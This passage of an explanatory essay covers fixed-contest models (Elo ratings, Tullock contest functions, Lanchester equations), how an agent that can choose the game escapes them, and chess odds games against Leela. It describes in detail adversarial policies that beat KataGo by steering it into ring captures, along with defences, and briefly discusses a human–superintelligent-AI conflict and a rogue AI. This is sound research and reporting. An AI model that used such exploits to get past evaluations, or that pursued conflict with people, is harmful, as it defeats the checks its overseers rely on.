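# Limits of fixed-contest models when a stronger agent can choose the game

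## How force-ratio and rating models turn a gap in strength into odds

A fixed-contest model is a formula that takes the strengths of two sides and returns each side's chance of winning. Chess federations use one such model to rate players, economists use another to study lobbying and lawsuits, and military analysts use a third for battles. All of them assume that two known sides meet in a known arena (the particular contest, with its setting, its permitted moves and its way of deciding a winner) and that neither may leave. A chess rating, for example, predicts who wins at chess. If one player could propose a different game, refuse to play, or buy the tournament, the rating gap would be the same, but it would no longer be clear what the gap predicts.

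### Ratings

The Elo system, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, gives every player one number, fitted to past results. If d is player A's rating minus player B's, then for A:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half. Equal ratings give an expected score of 50%, while a lead of 200 rating points gives 76%, 400 gives 91%, and 800 gives 99%. In terms of odds, each extra 400 rating points multiplies the ratio of A's expected score to B's by ten. After each game, the federation slightly raises the rating of the player who scored better than expected and lowers the other's. A player who keeps doing better than predicted therefore rises until the predictions match their results.

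The 400 in the Elo formula is an arbitrary choice of scale. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, describes its rating scale as arbitrary, with a class interval of 200 points. It officially uses printed tables, and an older FIDE commentary, *Some comments on the Rating system*, gives the formula as a close approximation to them. The level of a rating is also meaningless by itself, since adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change no prediction. A rating describes a player's standing in one pool of opponents at one game. The model also assumes that rating gaps add up along a chain of players, but Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) show in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that this need not hold.

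### Force ratios

Economists wanted something similar for contests in which the sides pay to compete. A contest success function turns each side's effort or resources into its probability of winning, and the most common version, which goes back to Gordon Tullock's work on rent-seeking, is the ratio form. If the first side commits x and the second commits y, then

first side's chance of winning = x^r/(x^r + y^r)

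The exponent r is the decisiveness of the contest. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, writes the same thing as odds: the ratio of the two chances equals (x/y)^r. With r = 1 the contest is a raffle in which each unit of resources buys one ticket. Other values of r stretch or squeeze the same advantage:

| Advantage in resources | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
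| 2:1 | 59% | 67% | 80% |
| 4:1 | 67% | 80% | 94% |
| 10:1 | 76% | 91% | 99% |

So a side with four times the resources loses one contest in three at r = 0.5 and about one in seventeen at r = 2. In *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, De Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues (2025) call the regime "poor-rewarding" when r is below 1 and "rich-rewarding" when r is 1 or more. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain in *Contest Functions* that the result becomes a lottery unaffected by effort as r approaches zero, while the side that commits even slightly more is certain to win as r grows without limit.

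Two entries in the table, 76% and 91%, match the Elo figures for 200 and 400 points because the two models are mathematically related. Jia and colleagues note that the logistic form, which includes Elo's formula, is the ratio form after a logarithmic change of scale, so a rating is in effect the logarithm of a strength. On the usual scale, a resource advantage of x to y equals 400 × r × log10(x/y) rating points. A 4:1 advantage therefore equals about 120 points at r = 0.5, 240 at r = 1 and 480 at r = 2.

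There is some evidence that real game-playing can follow this curve. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models on the board game Hex with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by playing itself, and rated snapshots of them by playing them against each other. Over the range where extra compute still helped, an agent with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two thirds of the time, about what the ratio form gives at r = 1. Jones compares this with a toy contest in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins, so a player with twice as many draws wins two times in three. Jones treats the match as a coincidence until it turns up in other games, which seems right for a result from one game on small boards.

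Two assumptions of the ratio form matter for an agent that can choose its contest. The first is that the odds between two contestants depend only on what those two commit, not on any third party. The second is scale invariance, which means that 4 against 1 must give the same odds as 400 against 100. Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, replaces scale invariance with a weaker condition that applies only to the part of each side's chance that effort creates. This gives a broader family in which each side's term is b + a·x^r, where a is a weight on the contestant's effort and b is a headstart held before any effort. If each side has a headstart of one unit and r = 1, the stronger side's chance of winning is 71% at 4 against 1 but still 80% at 400 against 100, so the weaker side has better odds in the smaller contest.

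Hirshleifer lets the chance of winning depend on the difference between the two commitments instead of their ratio. Under his logistic curve with a sensitivity of 0.04, a side that commits 40 against 10 wins 77% of the time, and one that commits 400 against 100 wins practically always. A side that commits nothing still has some chance. He thinks the ratio form suits a uniform battlefield with full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness, while the difference form suits fights with places of refuge, poor information and a winner who tires or gets distracted. Choosing between the formulas therefore requires assumptions about the terrain before anyone has measured either side's strength.

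Military analysts have an older model, Frederick Lanchester's equations of 1916, in which each side loses soldiers at a rate equal to the number of enemies firing times the effectiveness of each one. For aimed fire, the side with the larger product of effectiveness and numbers *squared* wins, so doubling an army is worth as much as making every soldier four times as effective. The Strategist's *Geek of the week* gives an example in which twenty aircraft beat ten equal ones and have seventeen left. If the ten are twice as good, the twenty still win, with fourteen left. The model leaves out chance, which is why Hirshleifer treats it as the ratio form with r pushed to infinity. The Strategist adds that such models leave out tactics, posture and mobility, and work best when the two sides' weapons are about equally effective. That last condition makes them hard to apply to a far more capable opponent.

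### What the formulas hold fixed

For all their differences, the Elo formula, the ratio form and Lanchester's equations share a set of background conditions:

- The players are given. No ally joins halfway through, and neither side splits or recruits.
- The arena is given. An Elo prediction for chess presupposes chess, and Lanchester's armies are already within range of each other.
- The permitted moves are given, along with the way of deciding who has won.
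- Both sides have to fight. The formulas give the chance of winning a contest that takes place, and contain no term for the chance that it never does.
- Each side's resources stay its own. A side can destroy the enemy's soldiers or outspend the enemy's budget, but it cannot enlist the soldiers or spend the budget.
- Strength comes down to one number per side. Lanchester starts with two, effectiveness and headcount, and then multiplies them into one.

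Richer models relax some of these assumptions. In the simulation by de Miguel-Arribas and colleagues, the winner of each contest keeps what the loser staked, so winning one contest improves the odds in the next, but the two stakes remain separate within each contest. In the Colonel Blotto game, as Paarporn and Marden define it in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), two players divide fixed budgets over several contests at once, but the list of contests is still given in advance.

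### Skill and force

The single number does not distinguish force from skill, and mixing them up causes much of the confusion about stronger opponents. Force is the material a side brings to a contest, such as soldiers, money or chess pieces. Skill is how well the side uses whatever it has. People call both a grandmaster and a superpower "strong", so they can easily use evidence about one kind of strength to draw conclusions about the other.

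The standard models sit at opposite ends here. An Elo rating measures skill and nothing else, because the rules of chess hand both players the same sixteen pieces. The basic ratio form counts force alone; Hirshleifer mentions that he is assuming equally effective resources on both sides and leaves the correction out. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* put it in, with a second parameter λ (lambda):

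first side's chance of winning = λx^r/(λx^r + y^r)

When the two sides commit equal force, the first side's odds are λ to 1, so λ measures its fighting skill or some other standing advantage. A side facing four times its own force needs a λ of 2 for an even chance at r = 0.5, a λ of 4 at r = 1 and a λ of 16 at r = 2. If its λ is 2, it wins half the time at r = 0.5 and 11% of the time at r = 2.

This depends on where the skill term goes. Hirshleifer suggested attaching a coefficient to the resources themselves, so that one good soldier counts as several ordinary ones. A fourfold coefficient then cancels a fourfold disadvantage at any level of decisiveness. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) is more general and allows each contestant its own efficiency and exponent. Skill might then mean getting more out of each *additional* unit. Suppose two contestants have equal efficiency but exponents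 of 2 and 1. At one unit each they are evenly matched, so evidence from small contests would not reveal this kind of skill, but at ten units each the first wins 91% of the time.

The force a side commits can differ from what it owns. In the same lecture notes on war, two nations fight over a prize, with r = 1 and equal costs per unit of effort. If the poorer nation's resources are worth at least a quarter of the prize, both nations choose the same war effort, and the richer one gains nothing from its extra wealth. Skill does help, since a nation with λ = 2 wins two times in three and, after costs, gets four times as much as its rival. The result is called the "paradox of power", though according to the notes it is partly built in, because the model lets a much poorer country be much better at fighting.

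Resources can also turn into skill. In Jones's Hex experiments, an agent could spend compute on training before the game or on searching ahead during it. Ten times more training made up for about fifteen times less search. Training compute ends up as skill, while search compute looks more like force, so the boundary between skill and force depends on when one starts counting. A modeler still has to separate the two, because a model fitted to skill gaps between equal armies can't predict what happens when the armies are unequal.

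### Leaving the fixed contest

An agent that is free of the listed conditions can depart from the fixed contest in four main ways. It can steer the dispute towards the game it plays best. It can avoid the contest by hiding, waiting or getting what it wants elsewhere. It can change the rules, including the rule that decides who has won. And it can take over the opponent's resources, which moves strength from one side of the formula to the other. Both kinds of strength can make these options available. A rich but mediocre chess player may buy the tournament, while a poor and clever one may persuade the arbiter. The weaker side may have the same options, and usually has more reason to look for them.

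A model understates the stronger side's advantage if that side gets its way more often than the model predicts, and overstates it if that side gets its way less often.

Some errors of this kind arise even when neither side changes the game. Until October 2025, FIDE treated every opponent of a player rated 2650 or more as at most 400 points weaker. By the Elo formula, a 2750 player should score about 95% against a 2250 player, but the cap lowered that expected score to 91%. ChessBase's *FIDE changes rating regulations* (2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, won all eleven of his games in weaker tournaments against opponents rated 2250 at most, and gained nine rating points. If the uncapped formula is right, the old rule understated his advantage in each game. The eleven wins alone are weak evidence for the uncapped formula, since a player with a 91% chance of winning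 each game would win all eleven about a third of the time.

A different kind of error arises when the contest can move to another game. The model may be exactly right about chess and still wrong about the dispute, because the overall chance of winning is an average over the games that might settle it, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a player is 400 points ahead and so has a 91% chance of winning at chess. If that player can divert half of all meetings into another game and win 99% of those, the overall chance rises to 95%, which is more than the rating implies. If the opponent can instead insist on a coin toss half the time, the overall chance falls to 70%, and the rating overstates the advantage. Going from 91% to 99% takes another 400 Elo points, as many as going from 50% to 91%, so percentages make changes near the top look smaller than they are.

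## What a rating does and does not predict inside one game

A rating can mislead even when both players stay within the game and obey its rules. The Elo formula predicts the result between any two players from one number each, so it is accurate only if A's results against B, and B's against C, determine A's results against C. This is often nearly true, but where it isn't, even the weaker player can sometimes exploit the discrepancy to do better than the ratings predict.

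### Adding up log-odds

Suppose A beats B in 55% of their games and B beats C in 55% of theirs, with no draws. The stronger player's odds in each pairing are 55 to 45, or 1.22. Under Elo, the odds multiply along the chain, so A's odds against C are 1.22 × 1.22 = 1.49, which is a chance of about 60%. Rating differences are proportional to the logarithm of the odds, so they add instead. A is about 35 points above B and B is about 35 above C, which puts A about 70 above C.

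A game does not have to be additive, even if it is transitive. A game is transitive if, whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A also usually beats C. Transitivity allows A to beat C 51% or 99% of the time, while additivity requires 60%.

Bertrand and colleagues show how far apart the two conditions can be with a family of three-player games. A beats both B and C with the same probability, γ (gamma), and B beats C with probability δ (delta). Both probabilities are above one half, so the game is transitive, with A the best player and C the worst. The trouble starts when γ is close to 50% and δ is close to 100%. Let γ be 55% and δ be 95%. Adding the log-odds of A against B to those of B against C gives A a 96% chance against C, but the true figure is 55%. If all three pairs play equally often, the best-fitting Elo ratings give these predictions:

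| Game | True chance for the first player | Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 39% |
| A against C | 55% | 71% |
| B against C | 95% | 79% |

Each prediction is wrong by 16 percentage points, and B's rating ends up 77 points above A's, although A is the better player and usually beats B. When everyone plays everyone equally often, Elo ranks players by their total scores, and B scores many points against C. In this family, Elo misorders A and B whenever δ is greater than 3γ − 1. With γ at 55%, this happens when B beats C more than 65% of the time.

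### Cycles and ratings with more than one number

Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive. Suppose one player always plays rock, one always plays paper and one always plays scissors. Each always beats one of the others and always loses to the third. Elo gives all three the same rating, so it predicts a 50% chance of winning in games whose results are certain. No set of single ratings can get all three games right, because any ranking puts someone above a player who beats them.

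Adding the log-odds around a triangle (A against B, B against C, and C against A) can detect such patterns. If Elo's assumption holds, the sum is zero. In a weak cycle where each player beats the next 55% of the time, it is 0.6 (in natural logarithms). In the 55% and 95% example above, it is 2.9, although that game contains no cycle. A large sum therefore shows that additivity fails, but not that transitivity fails. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) uses a general version of this idea, which splits any table of log-odds into an additive part and a cyclic remainder.

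David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed another approach, m-Elo, in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018). As Bertrand and colleagues describe it, m-Elo gives each player an Elo-style score and then adds one or more pairs of numbers to help predict the results that the score doesn't. The simplest version needs three numbers per player.

Bertrand and colleagues drop the separate Elo score and start from a single pair, u and v, for each player. The log-odds of player i beating player j are then u_i·v_j − v_i·u_j. Each player becomes a point on a plane, and rock, paper and scissors sit at equal distances around a circle centred on the origin. The authors prove that, apart from borderline cases, a game of this form is either fully cyclic or fully transitive. It is cyclic if the shape enclosing all the players contains the origin, and transitive if it does not. In the transitive case they rewrite the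 formula so that the two numbers have a plainer meaning:

log-odds of i beating j = c_i × c_j × (s_i − s_j)

Here s is a player's strength and c is their consistency. A very consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones, while an inconsistent player has close games with everybody. Elo is the special case in which everyone is equally consistent. This model fits the troublesome example almost exactly, with strengths of 2, 1.2 and 0 for A, B and C and consistencies of 0.1, 2.5 and 1. A is the strongest player and by far the least consistent.

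To test the method, Bertrand and colleagues hid a fifth of the entries in various tables of results and predicted them from the rest. In an artificial game built to satisfy Elo's assumption, both Elo and the two-number rating were almost perfect. In a purely cyclic game, Elo's typical error was 28 percentage points and the two-number rating's was well under one. In an even mixture of the two games, one pair of numbers did barely better than Elo (18 points of error against 19), but adding a second pair brought the error down to 5. In games played by computer programs, extra numbers helped most where cycles are common, as in Colonel Blotto. They did not improve predictions for Connect Four or a small version of the board game Quoridor, and Bertrand and colleagues do not know why. Two numbers are therefore often better than one, but no fixed quantity of numbers is enough for every game.

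### How the choice of opponents changes a rating

When additivity fails, a rating also depends on whom a player happens to meet. Hamilton and colleagues prove that for any such game there are at least two schedules that lead the same players, with the same skills, to different final ratings. Their condition is the failure of additivity, so the theorem covers transitive games too. For A, B and C, with γ at 55% and δ at 95%, the effect is large:

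| Pairs that play | A's rating minus B's | Implied chance that A beats B |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | +35 | 55% |
| All three, equally often | −77 | 39% |
| A–C and B–C | −477 | 6% |

A's true chance of beating B is 55% in every row. In the last row, A and B never meet, so their ratings come only from games against C, whom A barely beats and B crushes. The ratings in the first row predict A against B correctly, but only by implying that A would beat C 96% of the time, which is far too high. A and C never play each other in that row.

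Organisers often pair players with similar ratings, so ratings and schedules influence each other. Hamilton and colleagues cite an earlier finding that ratings may never settle under such a system, and say their theorem explains why. Because the schedule affects ratings, a player who can choose opponents has some control over their own rating without getting better at the game.

### Beating a Go program without being good at Go

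In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. They score by surrounding territory, and they capture enemy stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by finding its weaknesses. They trained an opposing program, the adversary, entirely on games against frozen copies of KataGo. It began with random play against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win. The adversary could check what KataGo's neural network would do in any position, but it had no access to the network's weights. During games, it could only make the normal moves, placing a stone or passing.

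The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead). Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

So the researchers trained another adversary against the patched program, and it found a different trick. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often one move before the capture. This "cyclic" adversary (the name refers to the ring, not to cycles among players) won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. It also won 97% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo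 searching 4,096 positions per move, which the researchers judge to be much stronger than the best humans. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

The same adversary loses to human amateurs, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. The results form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. The adversary's 97% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of roughly 600 Elo points, so a rating based only on those games would put it far above every human player. A rating based only on its games against amateurs would put it below them.

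People can learn the adversary's strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. The bot lost in the positions Pelrine chose despite its extra stones and greater general skill.

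The adversary stayed within the game of Go throughout. A rating averages a player's results over the positions its usual opponents lead it into. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, so it had rarely met these rings. An opponent who can steer the game into the positions where a player is weakest is in effect facing a weaker player, and a lower-rated opponent can do this too.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

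KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023. After more training, the adversary used a slightly different form of the same attack and won 47% of 400 games against that version when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One of these was nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo trained against them. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which is good at recognising local patterns, with a vision transformer, in case the old design was the cause. In each case they trained new adversaries against the defended program:

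| Defence | Positions searched per move by the defender | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four of these adversaries used some version of the ring attack. Another adversary found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version of KataGo, which needlessly let it capture two stones and then could not recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. It won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, already a superhuman setting, but did less well when KataGo searched further.

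The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won only 27% when KataGo searched sixteen times as many positions, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI. After the nine rounds of training, KataGo could beat every adversary from the earlier rounds. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's compute, still won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but a longer attempt to beat it at 4,096 positions stalled at 4%. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any one known attack takes few resources, but that attackers still have the advantage because they need only one attack that the defender has not seen.

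The attackers had a big advantage because they could practise for as long as they liked against a fixed copy of the defender. A human who lost to the ring trick would probably ask what had happened and avoid it next time. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program might defend itself by continuing to learn from its attackers. The experiments are strong evidence that a highly rated program can still have serious weaknesses, but weaker evidence about how long such a weakness would last in an opponent that learns from its defeats.

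Published tests of these attacks appear to cover KataGo versions only up to May 2024, so it is unclear whether the 2025 and 2026 versions are still vulnerable to them. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match in which he received a two-stone handicap in each game. Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that before the match most observers thought even one win would be a success, because KataGo had dominated earlier two-stone games against professionals. There is no sign in the reports that Shin used the ring attack.

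Shin also chose what kind of game to play, but he chose familiar positions. The two stones were worth a lead of about 17 points, which he had to protect. After losing the first game badly, he opened the second with a long, well-known sequence that settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He won that game by four and a half points and the third by eleven and a half, again aiming to avoid fights. This plan makes sense for anyone who starts ahead against a better player, because a quiet game gives the better player fewer chances to use their skill. The time limits also helped him, as he had five hours per game while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns. Three games are too few to show how much each factor contributed.

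### When ratings do predict well

Defenders of ratings can reply that these cases are unusual and that ratings predict well among similar players under stable conditions. Part of that accuracy comes from the players being nearly equal, which leaves little room for error. In a cycle where each player beats the next 55% of the time, Elo predicts 50% for every game and is off by only five percentage points.

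Bertrand and colleagues analysed more than 4.7 million online chess games between strong players. When they kept only pairs who had played each other more than 80 times, their method found a fully transitive ordering. Results from 1.7 million tournament games of StarCraft, a video game known for strategies that beat one another in cycles, were also mostly transitive, though less so than in chess. These findings support using ratings to rank such players, but give weaker support for the exact percentages they predict, which depend on additivity. The chess data also leave out games between players of very different strength, where the errors could be larger.

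Hamilton and colleagues prove that if the players' skills and the mix of pairings stay the same, there is exactly one set of ratings at which no player's rating is expected to change. They also prove that this set is the best fit the Elo model can give to the observed results. Elo therefore does about as well as one number per player can, so long as future games resemble past ones. Jones's Hex programs, whose results followed a simple curve, met this condition because they all came from the same training method.

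KataGo's history partly supports the reply. The program came out in 2019, and many professionals and amateurs used it for practice and analysis. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before they did. For about three years, KataGo's high rating was a good guide to how it would do against opponents who were trying to play good Go. Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues had earlier argued that games like Go become more transitive as players get better. That may still be true among players who are all trying to play well, but the adversaries show that it is not true of every possible opponent.

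The disagreement is therefore mostly about which opponents a player will meet. Past results are good evidence of how a player will do against similar opponents, but much weaker evidence of how it will do against an opponent who has studied that player and can practice against a copy of it.

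## Chess at material odds: how much force can skill replace?

Chess players of unequal strength can make a game more even by removing some of the better player's pieces before it starts. This handicap is called material odds, and a player who gives "queen odds" begins without a queen. Before ratings existed, people graded amateurs by the handicap they needed against a master. A "rook player" could play a master about evenly with an extra rook. These grades measured how much force makes up for a gap in skill, which ratings don't. Programs far better than any human have now played more than a million odds games against people online, so the trade-off between skill and force is probably better measured in chess than in any other contest.

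### An amateur with an extra queen

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested how many extra pieces an amateur needs to beat Stockfish 14, an engine with an estimated rating of about 3550. titotal was rated about 1100, which by the Elo formula gives about a one in 1.3 million chance of winning an even game. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal lost only one game out of ten. When it started without its two bishops, titotal and Stockfish won two games each. When it started without a rook, titotal needed about 20 games to draw one and another 30 to win one. When it started without a knight, titotal lost every game.

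titotal wrote up the experiment as a reply to an argument about AI. Robert Miles had compared humanity fighting a superintelligent AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, where the details hardly matter because the amateur is going to lose. titotal answered that an amateur can beat a much better player with an extra queen, and that some imbalance of resources will always be too great for intelligence to overcome. The post also admits that chess can't tell us what would count as a queen in a real conflict. It would have to be far more than 30% more people, since generals have often won while badly outnumbered, and secrecy, new technology and betrayal would all help the smarter side. On the other hand, a rogue AI that people caught early might still depend on them for its electricity and servers.

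The 30% comes from the usual piece values (queen 9, rook 5, bishop and knight 3, pawn 1), which give a full army 39 points and an army without a queen 30. The extra queen raised titotal's odds from 1 in 1.3 million to 9 to 1, a factor of about 12 million. For a 30% advantage to do that in the ratio form with a skill term, the decisiveness r has to be about 62. At r = 1, the same advantage would have raised titotal's chance only to one in a million. The even-game odds come from the Elo formula, which nobody can check across a gap of nearly 2,500 points, but even if titotal's real chance in an even game had been one in a thousand, r would still be about 35. A small material advantage can change the odds enormously in chess, and there is no reason to expect the same in wars or markets.

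The value of a piece in rating points also rises with the players' skill. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who thinks a knight is worth around 1,000 Elo points when the weaker player is near International Master level (about 2400), perhaps 600 points between himself and an 1800 player, and maybe 50 among eight-year-olds. Weak players soon lose pieces by accident, so an extra one at the start matters less.

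### The objection that Stockfish was the wrong opponent

Stockfish searches for the move that works best against perfect replies. When it is a queen down, every move loses against such replies, so this method gives it little basis for choosing the move most likely to confuse an amateur. A human master giving odds would set traps. Kaufman (2024), in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, compares giving up a rook with allowing a brilliant checkmate. Both lose against perfect play, but he prefers to allow the checkmate because even a grandmaster might miss it.

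Kaufman helps to run the odds-playing versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned chess by playing itself. At first the team used an ordinary Leela network with a setting called contempt, which made it play for complications. Later they trained networks for handicap games. Kaufman and another developer, Kolby Mcgowan, describe the training in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. A Leela network starts a piece down and plays between 100,000 and 500,000 games against a program that imitates human players. The two never swap colours, so a new network trained on these games learns good odds play for one side and typical human play for the other. It can then look for moves that a human is likely to answer badly.

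Two matches at knight odds show roughly how much the special training helped. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that the grandmaster David Navara beat the ordinary network in March 2024 with six wins, two losses and two draws. In December, Awonder Liang, rated almost the same as Navara, won one game, lost six and drew seven against the specialised network. In games with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move, Leela's score rose from 25% to 80%, a gain of about 430 Elo points. The two matches included only 16 such games, so the true gain could be much larger or smaller.

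The next improvement changed how Leela looks ahead. The longer an ordinary search runs, the more of its time it spends on the opponent's best replies, and eventually it finds the answers to its own traps and stops setting them. The programmer Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, fixed this by freezing the search's model of the opponent early. After a set number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, the program notes how often it has tried each reply and from then on samples replies in those proportions, mistakes included. It keeps searching normally for its own moves. In effect, it looks far ahead while planning against someone who doesn't. Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

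| Positions searched per move | Win rate, ordinary search | Win rate, search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, more computing time eventually made Leela play worse at queen odds. This strongly supports the objection to titotal's experiment, because it suggests that Stockfish's deep search may have been part of its problem. The change gained the Leela programs about 150 Elo points against humans online, less than one might expect from the table. Human mistakes are probably harder to predict than those of a fixed opponent.

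### What Leela can give away

In March 2025, just after that upgrade, Kaufman estimated what rating a human would need on Lichess, the website where the programs play, to break even with Leela in games of five minutes plus three seconds per move. His estimates were 2550 at queen odds, 3050 at rook odds and 3200 at knight odds. Magnus Carlsen's Lichess rating was 3131, so Kaufman expected even Carlsen to lose a match at knight odds. Lichess ratings run higher than FIDE ratings. In FIDE terms, he thought that at queen odds a typical International Master (2400) would come out ahead and a typical FIDE Master (2300) would come out behind. He recalled that ten years earlier the best engine had been about level with typical grandmasters at knight odds in blitz (games of a few minutes), and that giving them a queen would have sounded like a joke.

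Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, tested three of these handicaps in 2025. He drew a match at queen odds in bullet, which is faster than blitz. At knight odds in blitz, he won his first game, then lost thirteen and drew two. Other players in the world's top 50 had done worse against the same version, scoring 4% in 80 games without a win (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). Nakamura then tried rook odds, expecting the bigger handicap to make more of a difference, but lost again, by 9.5 to 4.5 (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*).

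People blunder when they are short of time, so critics could still discount results from fast games. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster rated 2473, had played Leela in eight slow games at knight odds that January, winning two, losing one and drawing five (Kaufman 2025, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*). In a larger test on 29 November, 19 strong players played Leela for prize money at a chess club in Jerusalem. They each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once on one home computer.

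Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 31 games at rook odds, of which Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, a score of 71%. By the Elo formula, that score means playing about 155 points above the opposition. The opponents' average rating was 2166, so Leela performed at 2321 without one of its rooks, slightly above the 2300 required for the FIDE Master title. With only 31 games, luck could easily move the 2321 figure by 100 points or more in either direction. It may also be a little low, because most of the players were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often better than their ratings. Kaufman estimates that a fair match in slow chess requires an opponent rated about 2400 at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds.

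In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to score above 50% over 30 consecutive blitz games against a Leela that had given up its queen for one of the opponent's knights. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so he allowed players an extra second per move. Masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games before somebody won the prize, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is above 2700, won it with a score of 20 to 14, after losing to Leela overall on his first day. A challenge at two-knight odds opened straight afterwards, and Kaufman expected it would again take a player of about that level to win.

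| Leela's handicap | Human's time | Opponents | Games | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1 min | Lichess bullet ratings above 3000 | 446 | 81% |
| Queen for a knight | 3 min + 1 s per move | Xiong | 34 | 41% |
| Knight | 3 min + 2 s | Nakamura | 16 | 88% |
| Rook | 3 min + 2 s | Nakamura | 14 | 68% |
| Rook | mostly 3 min + 2 s | World top 50, average 2714 | 59 | 75% |
| Knight | 60 min + 30 s | Benjamin, 2473 | 8 | 44% |
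| Rook | 90 min + 30 s | Jerusalem, average 2166 | 31 | 71% |

### How much the clock matters

Leela's performance rating at rook odds was 2909 in blitz against the top 50 and 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem, a difference of almost 600 points. Leela moved quickly in both, so nearly all of the extra time went to the humans. Nakamura's two blitz matches suggest that giving up a rook instead of a knight lowered Leela's rating by about 200 points, and Kaufman estimates the same gap for slow chess. Slowing the game down therefore helped the humans about three times as much as giving them an extra rook instead of an extra knight.

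The 600 is a rough figure because it compares elite grandmasters with much weaker players, and because the developers improved Leela between some of the blitz games and Jerusalem. But more time clearly helps the human, and in very fast games even a small increase can matter. At queen odds with one minute each, Leela easily beat even the strongest bullet players. Kaufman thinks the best of them need an extra second per move, or a second minute, to win more games than they lose. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* noted in early 2024 that extra time helps the weaker player more than the one giving odds. A human who can see that a position is dangerous may need several minutes to find the safe move.

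As a rough estimate, the program accounts for about 1,000 rating points of the improvement since titotal's experiment. At queen odds in blitz, Leela breaks even against players with a FIDE rating of about 2350, and subtracting 600 points for a slow game gives 1750. titotal, who mentions no time limit for the human side, was rated about 1100 and scored 90% against Stockfish, which implies a break-even rating of about 720. The 600-point adjustment comes from a different handicap and much stronger players, so the estimate could be off by hundreds of points. Even so, titotal's result greatly understated how well a program can play without a queen. His more general claim still holds, because there is always some handicap large enough for an ordinary player to beat Leela.

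Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer, objects that blitz results show only how easily people overlook things when they hurry. Replying in *Queen for Knight challenge*, Kaufman (2026) partly agrees. He thinks a strong grandmaster in blitz plays about as well as a 2200 player with half an hour, and that a human who loses with a full extra queen has usually made a fairly obvious blunder. With smaller handicaps, he finds that blunders explain only some of the losses and that Leela also wins by slowly outplaying people. The Jerusalem games support him, since the players had plenty of time and the Leela Chess Zero project attributes most of their losses to deep complications rather than obvious mistakes.

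### Why the side with more pieces should trade

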